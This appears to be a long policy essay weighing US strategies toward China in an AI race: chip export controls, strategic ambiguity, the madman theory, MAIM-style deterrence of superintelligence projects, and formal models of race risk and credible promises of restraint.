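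Uncertainty about whether the United States would defend Taiwan does not necessarily restrain both China and Taiwan. If both put the chance of intervention at 50 percent, Beijing might find that low enough to risk an invasion while Taipei finds it high enough to risk declaring independence. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, a formal model of the policy, relies on a stronger kind of uncertainty, in which nobody knows the odds either. If the chance of intervention could be anything from 20 to 80 percent and both governments are cautious, Beijing plans for 80 and Taipei for 20. China then behaves as if the United States would defend the island, and Taiwan behaves as if it would not. A clear commitment could not produce both effects, because a promise to stay out would invite an attack and a firm promise to defend Taiwan would tempt it to spend less on its own defense.

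The argument depends heavily on that caution. If Beijing tends to be optimistic, it will plan for 20 percent, and the same policy will encourage an invasion.

Several critics object to the policy even when a steady government carries it out. Just Security's *Strategic Ambiguity Isn't Working to Deter China on Taiwan* argues that ambiguity discourages allies, because each waits for another to commit. Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* argues that ambiguity made sense in 1982, when the strait was practically uncrossable and the United States and China both wanted a bargain against the Soviet Union, but that those conditions no longer hold. If so, the early decades of peace were partly due to the difficulty of crossing the strait.

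A conditional pledge might also restrain both parties without keeping either guessing. The United States could say that it would defend Taiwan unless Taiwan declared independence. According to Heritage Foundation's *Should the USA Maintain Its Policy of Strategic Ambiguity Towards Taiwan?*, most serious proposals for greater clarity attach conditions. Alliances have often made such pledges. Benson, in *Constructing International Security*, counted 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to allies. Of these, 74 promised to defend the ally no matter what, while 139 applied only if a country outside the alliance started the conflict. The condition is hard to write, since a government in Taipei could move toward independence in steps too small to count as a declaration.

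Ambiguity over Taiwan also requires the United States to keep its aims steady. In September 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met at the White House, the top US envoy to Beijing said that American policy toward Taiwan had not changed (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). A government can say this without saying what it would do in a war.

The comparison between Taiwan and an AI race is loose, apart from Taiwan's importance to the supply of chips. The race has no obvious equivalent of Taipei, a partner that Washington wants both to protect and to restrain. American laboratories come closest, because they might take more risks if they were certain the government would shield them from the consequences. But Washington can restrain them by law, so it has less need to keep them guessing.

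### Staying flexible

The argument for flexibility is closest to what American officials have said about chips. AI hardware improves quickly, and a government that bound itself in 2022 never to license a particular chip might by now be banning something obsolete. Bessent reasoned this way about the H20 in July 2025, saying Nvidia could sell it if Huawei and other Chinese companies already had an equivalent, and that refusing would only push customers toward other suppliers. David Sacks, then the president's AI policy adviser, called the H20 "a heavily deprecated chip" and said the policy of not selling China state-of-the-art chips still stood. Both remarks appear in Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025).

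In the same interview, Bessent gave leverage as a second reason. He called the H20 control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where American and Chinese officials had held trade talks. Asked whether this was a quid pro quo, he said it was "all part of a mosaic" in which each side had things the other wanted.

The US-China talks in London offer some support for ambiguity. CSIS's *London Calling* recounts that the United States had answered China's controls on rare earths with new controls of its own on jet engines, ethane and chip-design software. After the talks, Washington announced that it would lift some export controls in return for easier access to certain rare earths. It couldn't have made that trade if it had committed to never easing its controls. The trade didn't settle the dispute, though, and China announced more rare-earth controls that October.

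Bargaining over an export control also makes the original reason for it harder to believe. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it was requiring a license for the H20 because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In June, Bessent cited the control to Congress as proof that the administration was not easing up on China, and denied any quid pro quo. By August he was defending the revenue-sharing deal by saying that the H20 raised no national security issue, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent Nvidia AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be Beta Test* (2025). He could consistently hold that the chip was a minor risk and useful to trade, but a Chinese official who is told that the next control is about security has reason to suspect that it is an opening bid in a negotiation.

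Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought Beijing had won more than the chip. China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable, he wrote, and "They have finally succeeded." He also asked why allies should accept tougher limits on their own exports if Washington would trade its own away. The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025) added that giving ground may encourage Beijing to make new demands. These objections apply to using controls as leverage, even if the administration had planned every step in advance. The reversals, however, cause the uncertainty that the same article describes for companies making investment decisions.

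A flexible policy can also be predictable. The US could publish Bessent's test as a rule, for example that Chinese companies may buy any American chip no better than the best one Chinese manufacturers sell in volume. The limit would rise as Chinese chips improved, but the rule would stay the same. Officials would still have to decide which chips count as equivalent, but other governments would know what standard they were applying.

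Washington has instead kept its flexibility by reviewing H200 exports case by case. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips, H200s and AMD's rough equivalent, to companies with Chinese ties. That was about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested in the same applications, according to a House committee report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Licenses give Washington leverage only if China wants the chips, and in November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s to China even though it had approvals.

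### The "madman" strategy

A bolder claim is that erratic behavior is itself an advantage. Richard Nixon called this the "Madman Theory" and hoped that North Vietnam would make peace if it thought he might do anything. Daniel Ellsberg had argued in a 1959 lecture that, if war is terrible enough, a blackmailer can get his way when others believe he is "at least 1% likely to do anything". This is much like Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. Ellsberg later explained that he had meant this as a warning about America's adversaries, not as advice.

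In Schelling's version, the danger is that events may get out of the leader's control, while a leader using the madman strategy has to persuade others that he might start the disaster himself. Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, argue that the madman strategy usually fails because the target misses the message, disbelieves it, or sees no point in giving in to someone who will make new demands anyway.

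Nixon's attempt shows the first problem. In 1969 he secretly put some nuclear forces on alert to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. He chose forces whose movements the American public and allies were unlikely to notice. Soviet officials saw that something had changed but did not know why, and Moscow kept the same position on Vietnam. The alert also required the air force to relax some safety rules, and a nuclear-armed B-52 came close to an accident. A steady government can fail in this way too if its signals are too obscure. The other two problems mainly affect leaders whose threats are implausible or whose aims keep changing.

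*Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, a later article by Seitz and Talmadge (2025), applies the same criticism to Bessent's "strategic uncertainty". Trump had justified trade measures against Canada by citing its defense spending, fentanyl smuggling and unfair trade, so Canadian officials couldn't tell which concession would end them. They also had little reason to expect any concession to last, because Trump had reopened a trade agreement he had negotiated himself. Seitz and Talmadge accept that he won concessions from Britain, but attribute them mainly to American economic strength. That seems likely, though we can't know how the talks would have gone under a calmer president.

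The evidence is mixed. In laboratory negotiations, people have won concessions by showing inconsistent emotions. *Madman or Mad Genius?* argues that researchers have underestimated the strategy's benefits abroad, but it also finds serious obstacles to it at home. Baliga, whose model with Sjöström is the best formal case for one kind of ambiguity, mostly rejects the madman theory in Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?*. The two positions are consistent because the small state in that model knows what it wants, and its enemies know how it will behave if they attack.

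*Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus 2019) gives the most useful account of when apparent madness helps. McManus distinguishes leaders who rationally pursue extreme aims from those who don't weigh consequences at all, and leaders who seem mad on a few issues from those who seem mad on everything.

| How far the trait extends | Extreme aims, pursued rationally | Decisions made without weighing consequences |
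|---|---|---|
| Certain issues only | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland in 1938) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) |
| Everything | Harmful (Saddam Hussein facing George W. Bush) | Harmful (Qaddafi facing Reagan) |

McManus argues that Britain gave way over the Sudetenland partly because important officials believed or hoped that Hitler's extreme aims stopped at uniting Germans. An opponent who thinks a leader will always want more expects a fight sooner or later and may prefer to have it now. McManus herself says that four cases can't prove a theory, and the United States was so much stronger than Iraq and Libya that it could attack them without much risk. Khrushchev, whom she places among the leaders who don't weigh consequences, is a further warning, because his threats did not drive the Western powers out of Berlin.

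In this scheme, the leader with the best prospects is also the most predictable of the four, refusing to move on one issue and taking ordinary positions on the rest. In AI policy, this would be a government that bargained freely over old chips but would accept almost any harm to itself to punish, say, the theft of its most advanced models. China could predict nearly all of what such a government would do.

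## The case for clear pressure through fixed chip controls and stated red lines

Some strategists want the United States to be both predictable and tough. One proposal is to ban sales of the best AI chips to China and keep the ban whatever happens in trade talks. Another is to announce which AI projects no state may pursue and threaten to disable any that go ahead. Both rest on the idea that a rival should know exactly what it faces, but the chip ban aims for a large American lead, while the threat aims to stop any country from turning a lead into dominance.

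### A stable ban and a safe lead

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022, when the chip controls began, that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies. In *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), an interview with The Wire China, he explained that this meant holding back more than the newest generation of chips. He combined it with a "small yard, high fence" policy of strictly banning a few technologies with serious military uses and trading normally in nearly everything else. He would include the H200 in the ban because Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and the chip would solve that problem.

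Chris McGuire, one of three experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, calls chip controls the only American policy that can slow China's AI progress, since China matches or beats the United States in data, talent and electricity. When Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, McGuire put the chip at more than six times the power of the best American one then available in China. Three million of them in a year would at least triple the computing power that China could add at home. (Actual sales have been far smaller.)

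The safety argument for a lead is that it gives a laboratory time to test its models. A laboratory one month ahead of its rival loses first place if it spends two months testing a model, but one with a year's lead stays ahead. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, make a version of this argument, but only for some futures. They ask whether superintelligence (AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself) is within reach, whether breakthroughs are hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The possible answers form eight combinations, five of which show how much the value of chip controls depends on those answers.

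| Superintelligence in reach? | Catching up | China racing? | What follows for controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Yes | Tighten them as far as the government can enforce them |
| Yes | Hard | No | Guard chips, models and talent, with room for the US to slow down by itself |
| Yes | Easy | Yes | Useless if China has good chips of its own, otherwise a way to buy time |
| No | Hard | Yes | Still useful, if they don't hinder the spread of American AI elsewhere |
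| No | Easy | Yes | Little benefit, and possibly harmful |

Among the futures with superintelligence, Washington has comfortable room to slow down by itself only in the one where breakthroughs are hard to copy and China isn't racing. If China is racing and catching up is hard, Sullivan and Feldman expect something closer to a second Manhattan Project, and they think an agreement on mutual restraint would be fragile. So they would make the controls tightest in the situation where a lead is least likely to produce caution. Even with a comfortable lead, the companies would still have to choose caution, and Sullivan and Feldman themselves observe that many leading American laboratories put their resources into huge training runs rather than safe deployment.

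Sullivan also thinks the narrowness of the ban signaled restraint. By controlling only a few products, Washington showed that it could do much more and was choosing not to, which gave Beijing a reason to keep its retaliation small. China did respond fairly mildly to the chip controls, limiting exports of materials such as gallium and germanium. Trump's 145 percent tariffs in 2025 showed no such restraint, and China retaliated hard. But Sullivan is judging his own policy, and the controls expanded in 2023 and again with the AI Diffusion Rule, so a Chinese official could reasonably have wondered how much further they would go.

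### Keeping controls out of trade talks

A government can't trade away a truly fixed ban, and supporters of such bans see this as a strength. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China as part of negotiations over rare earths, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on two House committees, objected in a letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025). They pointed out that the law provides for export controls to protect national security and to further American foreign policy. The second purpose gives an administration some room to argue that a trade deal qualifies. In a press release, the Office of Rep. Meeks argued that using the controls as leverage puts their credibility at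 risk.

Republicans have objected too. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, was among twenty experts who wrote to Lutnick the next day. MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China* reports that Pottinger later testified alongside Jon Finer, a senior Biden official. Pottinger asked Congress to reverse the decision on chip sales, prevent similar ones, and press the Netherlands and Japan to fully match American controls.

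They worry in part that concessions invite new demands. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, another of the Council on Foreign Relations experts, argues that China has learned from the reversals that Washington backs down under pressure, and that this weakens any future control. China may have begun to learn this earlier. Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* reports that Trump lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in 2018 after a personal request from Xi.

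A permanent ban also has a drawback. Schelling's point about coercion implies that it can slow Chinese laboratories down but gives them no reason to behave differently, because the ban stays in place whatever they do. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, calls for a "floor of stability" between the two countries and expects a stronger United States to have more leverage in talks on managing AI's risks. If the United States will never negotiate over chips, that leverage has to come from something else.

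American policy in late 2026 falls short of a fixed ban. Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the November rule on overseas data centers gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. Two weeks after the rule, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington would tighten controls if it found that advanced chips had reached China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). His statement at least ties the penalty to a condition, but smugglers could trigger it without Beijing's approval.

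### Dependable sales

An equally clear policy would be to sell China good chips reliably and on published terms. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the H20 reversal partly as a clash between this approach, in which the permitted chip level rises on a sliding scale, and the older aim of halting China's progress.

A ban shuts American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leaves it to Chinese competitors. The strategic argument against a ban is that Washington could threaten to stop selling chips to a country that depends on them, but would have nothing left to withhold if it had already banned all sales. The threat works only if that country trusts that sales will continue as long as it complies, so the sales have to be dependable.

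Liu objects that China doesn't intend to stay dependent and buys chips now to learn from them and build its own later. If that is right, American leverage shrinks every year, and Washington would have to use it early or lose it. Sullivan denies that the controls caused China's push for its own chips, since Chinese leaders had made domestic chips a national priority before the controls existed.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that the choice between denying and selling chips depends on how near superintelligence is. If it is close and only the best chips can reach it, a delay of a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage. American companies would mostly just lose customers under a blockade if AI is becoming an ordinary commodity. In February 2026, Brookings judged that progress had stalled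 and favored looser controls. That judgment is now out of date because AI capabilities have advanced quickly since then. But the pace of progress is only one of Sullivan and Feldman's three questions. Chip controls would still protect little if AI advances quickly but is easy to copy.

Their framework is also hard to reconcile with fixed controls, because Sullivan and Feldman ask officials to update the odds of each future and adjust policy as those odds change. A ban based on such odds is conditional, even if nobody has published the conditions.

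Both policies depend on enforcement. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes reports of widespread smuggling and alleged grey markets in Malaysia and Singapore. According to an opinion piece in The Washington Times, buyers who can't get older chips legally also have less reason to stay in channels that governments can monitor. If chips get past a ban, Washington could end up with a smaller lead than it planned and a rival that resents the ban just as much.

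### When a rival that is behind takes risks

That combination is dangerous in a formal model of technology races. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to use a powerful but risky technology. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which may rise by chance each period. The state then decides whether to wait or deploy a version of the technology. Deploying a more capable version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely. The payoff is 0 for winning, −*e* for losing, and −1 for each state in a disaster, where *e* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the states.

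A simplified case shows why a state that is behind might gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits, which has a payoff of −*e*. It has time for one attempt with technology it doesn't fully understand. Success has a payoff of 0, but there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster, which has a payoff of −1. If the attempt fails harmlessly, the other state wins. The expected payoff of the attempt is −0.1 − 0.7*e* for a state close behind, with a 20 percent chance of success, and −0.1 − 0.88*e* for one far behind, with a 2 percent chance.

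| Position | Enmity (*e*) | Gamble | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind | 0.2 | −0.24 | −0.20 | Wait |
| Close behind | 0.6 | −0.52 | −0.60 | Gamble |
| Far behind | 0.6 | −0.63 | −0.60 | Wait |

The full model has the same pattern. When enmity is high, the most dangerous rival is one that is behind but still capable of winning. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance with technology it understood better, so the risk of disaster would fall. When enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is too far back to have much chance, it does not take the risk, and catching up makes the race riskier. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are level have little reason to cheat if they may get caught, and those far behind give up, but those in between can still win only by cheating.

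This gives some support to Sullivan's case for withholding more than the newest chips, because a modest lead over a hostile rival may be worse than a very large one. It also undermines the claim that a lead always leaves room for caution, because a leader whose rival is about to gamble may deploy early to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

It is hard to say where China falls. In 2025 Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of AI deterrence, put the United States and China only months apart. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) relays a CNBC report that tighter limits on access to Nvidia chips, together with limits on copying American models, could widen the gap through 2027. A wider gap might persuade Beijing to give up on the frontier, or it might move China from a close race into a position where gambling is to its advantage.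 The ban could also raise enmity, and in the model more enmity never lowers the risk. Stafford and colleagues warn against simply trying to widen or narrow the gap between great powers, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

Safety research can also raise the risk of disaster. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, the laggard can hold off from deploying its most capable technology when that technology has more than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster at each attempt. Below that level, both states always deploy the most capable version they have. A small improvement in safety can therefore raise the total risk by leading states to deploy technology they would otherwise have held back. Further improvements then reduce the risk.

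The model is a limited test of chip policy. It fixes the rate of progress, so it can't represent a ban slowing a rival's research or provoking the rival to invest more. It also assumes that both states consider a shared disaster worse than losing.

### Threatening to disable a bid for dominance

Stated red lines address the same fear of losing by making it harder for anyone to win outright. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They reasoned that sole control of superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, so rivals would try to disable any project that came close to it. A state that expects its project to be disabled has less reason to start one.

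MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it threatens to make the project fail rather than to retaliate after an attack, as nuclear deterrence does. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, argues that states would be tempted to attack threatening AI projects even without a deterrence policy. To make this less chaotic, it calls for an explicit escalation ladder, a series of increasingly serious responses tied to particular kinds of behavior. A state that first learned of a red line when its project failed might conclude that a war had begun. If it knew the ladder, it could recognize a limited response as a warning and stop. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that ignores several warnings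 and keeps fortifying its project gives the others good evidence of its intentions.

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay in favor of MAIM, would combine it with stronger chip controls, but the two policies conflict over how well to protect data centers. In the most dangerous future they describe, Sullivan and Feldman want American data centers protected against theft and sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protection that others could see as a drastic escalation, because deterrence depends on projects staying vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of military strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A country that can neither buy the chips nor stop the project might consider war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state with a weak AI program, such as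 Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models.

### Seeing progress and drawing the line

A state can't enforce a red line if it can't tell when somebody has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that cost much less than its American counterparts. Progress may also come suddenly or in many places at once. Spying on a rival's laboratories also looks much the same as stealing from them.

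Even good monitoring could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival makes a real bid for dominance in 5 percent of years. Spies detect 90 percent of real bids and raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. Real alarms then come in 4.5 percent of years and false ones in 9.5 percent, so about two alarms in three are false. A state that waits for better evidence may act too late, and if it thinks its rival is making the same calculation, it has a reason to strike first.

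Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for transparency and inspections would improve visibility. They are right that the problem isn't unique to deterrence. But a policy that relies on threats requires better information about rivals than one that doesn't, and the inspections require cooperation that rivals don't yet have.

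Critics also say that no agreed point triggers the threat. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* stresses that there must be a level of progress that others can detect and stop in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, meaning fully autonomous AI research as opposed to today's AI-assisted research. The critic David Abecassis objects that recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that states could agree on earlier lines if necessary. The boundary is also gradual, because a laboratory could hand over 80 percent of its research to AI, then 90, then 99, without crossing the line on any particular day.

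Hendrycks and Khoja also answer that precise red lines are useful but not essential, which brings them close to the advocates of strategic ambiguity. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. The comparison has a weakness, because everyone would notice the grid going down but might not notice an AI project passing a threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja do not want the vagueness to last, and would use continuing talks to clarify how each state would respond to specific developments.

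### Whether the prize outweighs the threat

The prize may be too large for the threat to work. Suppose a state values holding back at 50, a successful bid for dominance at 100 and a failed bid at 0. The bid is a bad gamble if rivals have more than a 50 percent chance of disabling it. If success is worth 1,000, rivals need more than a 95 percent chance of disabling the bid to make it a bad gamble.

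Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whose objection Hendrycks and Khoja quote, think the problem is worse than this. A state that gives up its AI program loses roughly what it would lose if a rival disabled it. In the example, a failed bid would then be worth 50, the same as holding back. The state would risk nothing by trying, so a threat would deter it only if failure were certain.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat should apply to especially dangerous methods such as recursion, not to AI development in general. This is a good reply if the rival believes the threat is limited in this way. The rival then has something to lose again, because it can keep the rest of its AI program by avoiding recursion and may lose much more if it goes ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM is useful even if it only slows a determined state, because protecting a project against sabotage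 takes resources away from research.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is more pessimistic. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear the other's victory more. In an extreme case of the race model, where losing is 90 percent as bad as a shared disaster and waiting means certain defeat, a state would accept up to a 90 percent chance of disaster in return for winning the rest of the time.

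That calculation holds only if whoever waits is certain to lose. A state that could reliably stop its rival's project would have another choice, which MAIM is meant to provide. But each state would also have to believe that the other would leave its permitted work alone, and a threat alone can't establish that.

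## The case for a credible promise of restraint

A country that expects to pull ahead in AI could try to reassure its rivals by showing them that it would not use its lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this strategy "restraint" and define it narrowly. The United States would keep building powerful AI and might become able to overwhelm any other country, but it would convince its adversaries beforehand that it would not threaten their survival (what Patell and Guest call "trampling"). It could still outgrow them, outcompete them and refuse to sell them chips.

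Patell and Guest argue that the United States would be promising restraint in its own interest, not as a favor to its adversaries. Reassurance makes a preventive attack less likely, and a war with a country as strong as China would do the United States great harm even if it won. Washington would give up only the option of destroying another country. There is a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States at times structured its nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable instead of trying to be able to win a nuclear war.

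A more serious worry, which Patell and Guest leave to future research, is that rivals will respond to such promises by asking for more. A promise to respect other countries' sovereignty seems a natural place to stop, since the United States has already accepted that principle in the UN Charter. But Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, so even this limited pledge could lead to a dispute over the island.

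The strategy is worthwhile only if some government might attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that one would. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. The first reason is getting weaker as AI improves. They also note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. If they are right, it is easy to justify small concessions for the sake of reassurance now, but not very large ones.

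### Other versions of restraint

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes a promise that would apply earlier, a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. Mazarr, a strategist at the research organization RAND, offers this as an alternative to MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for dominance by threatening to disable them. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other without using nuclear weapons, and that threatening to try would leave both ready to attack at the slightest provocation. He also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backward, because the nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate, not on threats to strike first.

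Mazarr admits that promises alone would be too weak because the two governments trust each other so little. His strategy relies mostly on resilience. The United States would disperse and harden its data centers, protect critical infrastructure, keep pace in AI, and retain enough ability to retaliate that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the country to be able to survive the transition to advanced AI, whatever course it takes.

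A resilient country has less need to trust its rival's intentions. But this depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single moment that offers total dominance. If one country made a sudden leap, dispersed data centers might not protect the other.

In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" to mean an overall foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more emphasis on trade and diplomacy. They argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance is no existential threat to a country with a nuclear deterrent, so Washington could rely less on punitive economic measures. They favor lighter regulation and heavy investment at home rather than slowing AI down. Still, a government that had followed a policy of restraint for years would find it easier to convince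 others that it didn't want to dominate them. Lonergan and Jensen acknowledge that the overseas raids and threats of land grabs in the first year of Trump's second term are at odds with such a policy.

### A leader that may be restrained or aggressive

Patell and Guest use a formal model to ask when a rival would believe a promise of restraint. In the model, state A is on course for a decisive strategic advantage and is either restrained or aggressive. A knows which it is, but its rival, state B, doesn't.

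1. A sends a signal with a cost of *m*, which may be zero.
2. B sees the signal and either attacks early, which costs each side *c*, or waits.
3. If B waited, A gets its advantage and either exploits it or leaves B alone.

An aggressive A gains *V*<sub>D</sub> from exploiting the advantage, while a restrained A would gain nothing from it. B would lose *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*, so B would choose war over being trampled. In the table, *c* is 10, *V*<sub>D</sub> is 50 and *V*<sub>B</sub> is 40, and the signal ties A's hands, meaning that A loses *m* only if it breaks its word.

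| Outcome | Restrained A | Aggressive A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks early | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| B waits and A leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B waits and A exploits its advantage | −*m* | 50 − *m* | −40 |

Suppose the penalty for breaking the pledge is 30. An aggressive A would break it anyway and come out 20 ahead. B can work this out, so the pledge gives B no protection against an aggressive A. If the penalty is 50, A gains nothing by breaking the pledge. A pledge that ties hands therefore works only if the penalty *m* is at least *V*<sub>D</sub>. Both kinds of state then make the pledge and keep it, so B can rely on it without knowing which kind it faces.

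Sunk costs cannot reassure B at all. Suppose A pays *m* at once, whatever it does later, for instance by funding an expensive joint research center. The payment can reassure B only if a restrained state would make it and an aggressive one would not. A restrained A that doesn't pay is attacked and loses 10, so it will pay up to 10 to prevent the attack. An aggressive A that pays avoids the same loss and also gains 50 from exploiting its advantage, so it will pay up to 60. An aggressive state will therefore pay any amount that a restrained one would. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

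Threats should have the opposite result. The state that wants a prize most is also the most likely to fight for it, so its willingness to spend money makes its threat more believable. With restraint, B should fear the state that wants the prize most.

In the basic model, no pledge, however large, can reveal whether A is aggressive or restrained. To do so, it would have to make an aggressive A prefer an immediate war, with a payoff of −10, to anything it could do after pledging. Breaking the pledge gives A 50 − *m*, which is no better than −10 once *m* reaches 60. But an aggressive A can also keep the pledge without losing anything, so it will always imitate a restrained state.

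Patell and Guest therefore add a loss, *r*, that only an aggressive A suffers if it leaves its advantage unused, because it fears that B will catch up. The signal then separates the two kinds of state if *m* is at least *V*<sub>D</sub> + *c*, here 60, and *r* is at least *c*, here 10. For example, if *m* is 65 and *r* is 15, an aggressive A that makes the pledge ends up at −15 whether it keeps or breaks it. It does better to make no pledge and accept war, which leaves it at −10.

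Under separation, B learns whether A is aggressive, but war follows whenever A is. The pledge of 50 in the basic model keeps the peace whether or not A is aggressive, and A gives up less by making it.

### Why a public promise may cost too little to break

A public promise seems unlikely to carry a penalty of 50 in this example. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Other governments normally punish a broken promise by cooperating less in future, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation.

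Patell and Guest call the general difficulty the "power shift" problem. The penalty for breaking a promise has to matter even after the country that made it has become far stronger and richer. A sum that would be painful for the United States today might be trivial after an AI-driven economic boom. Damage to its reputation would still matter somewhat, since a country might prefer being prosperous and admired to ruling a hostile world by force. But Patell and Guest think this is probably too little to make a promise credible by itself.

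### When the promiser's aims change

A promise of restraint also has to survive a type shift, which is a change in the state's aims after it makes the pledge. An election can bring in more aggressive leaders, or the same leaders can become more aggressive as they get closer to dominance.

To represent this, Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained A becomes aggressive with probability *p* before it decides whether to exploit its advantage. B expects to lose *p* × *V*<sub>B</sub>, or 40*p*, if it waits and 10 if it attacks, so it waits only if *p* is at most 25 percent. In general, the limit is *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>.

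Suppose each presidential election had a one-in-eight chance of bringing in a government that would break the pledge. The chance that at least one election brings in such a government is 23 percent over two elections and 33 percent over three. B could accept the risk of waiting only if it expected the dangerous period to end before the third election.

The formula assumes that the newly aggressive leaders would exploit the advantage. If the penalty for breaking the pledge is 50 and they value dominance at 50, they gain nothing by breaking it. The danger comes from leaders who value dominance more, say at 80. A larger penalty therefore gives some protection against a type shift, unlike a signal that only reveals the present government's good intentions.

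The limit also depends on how bad war and trampling would be for B. If B's loss from an early war were 30 instead of 10, as it might be between nuclear powers, B would wait at any probability up to 75 percent. Resilience would also raise the limit. If B could protect enough of its forces and industry to reduce its loss from trampling from 40 to 20, the limit would rise from 25 to 50 percent. But an American promise would become more believable in this way only if China became more resilient, and the measures Mazarr describes would mostly protect the United States.

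### What the rival doesn't know

In the model, B is certain that A will get a decisive advantage. A real government would doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States would get it, and whether Washington would use it to dominate others. Patell and Guest argue that these doubts make reassurance much easier.

Suppose Beijing sees a 70 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that the United States would get it if it is, and a 50 percent chance that an American government with that advantage would trample China. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 28 percent, just above the 25 percent limit. Washington could lower it to about 22 percent by persuading Beijing that the chance of being trampled was 40 percent. If Beijing were certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, Washington would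 have to bring that chance down to 25 percent.

The promise may not have to last forever. If Beijing expects to catch up within ten years, it needs reassurance only for those ten years.

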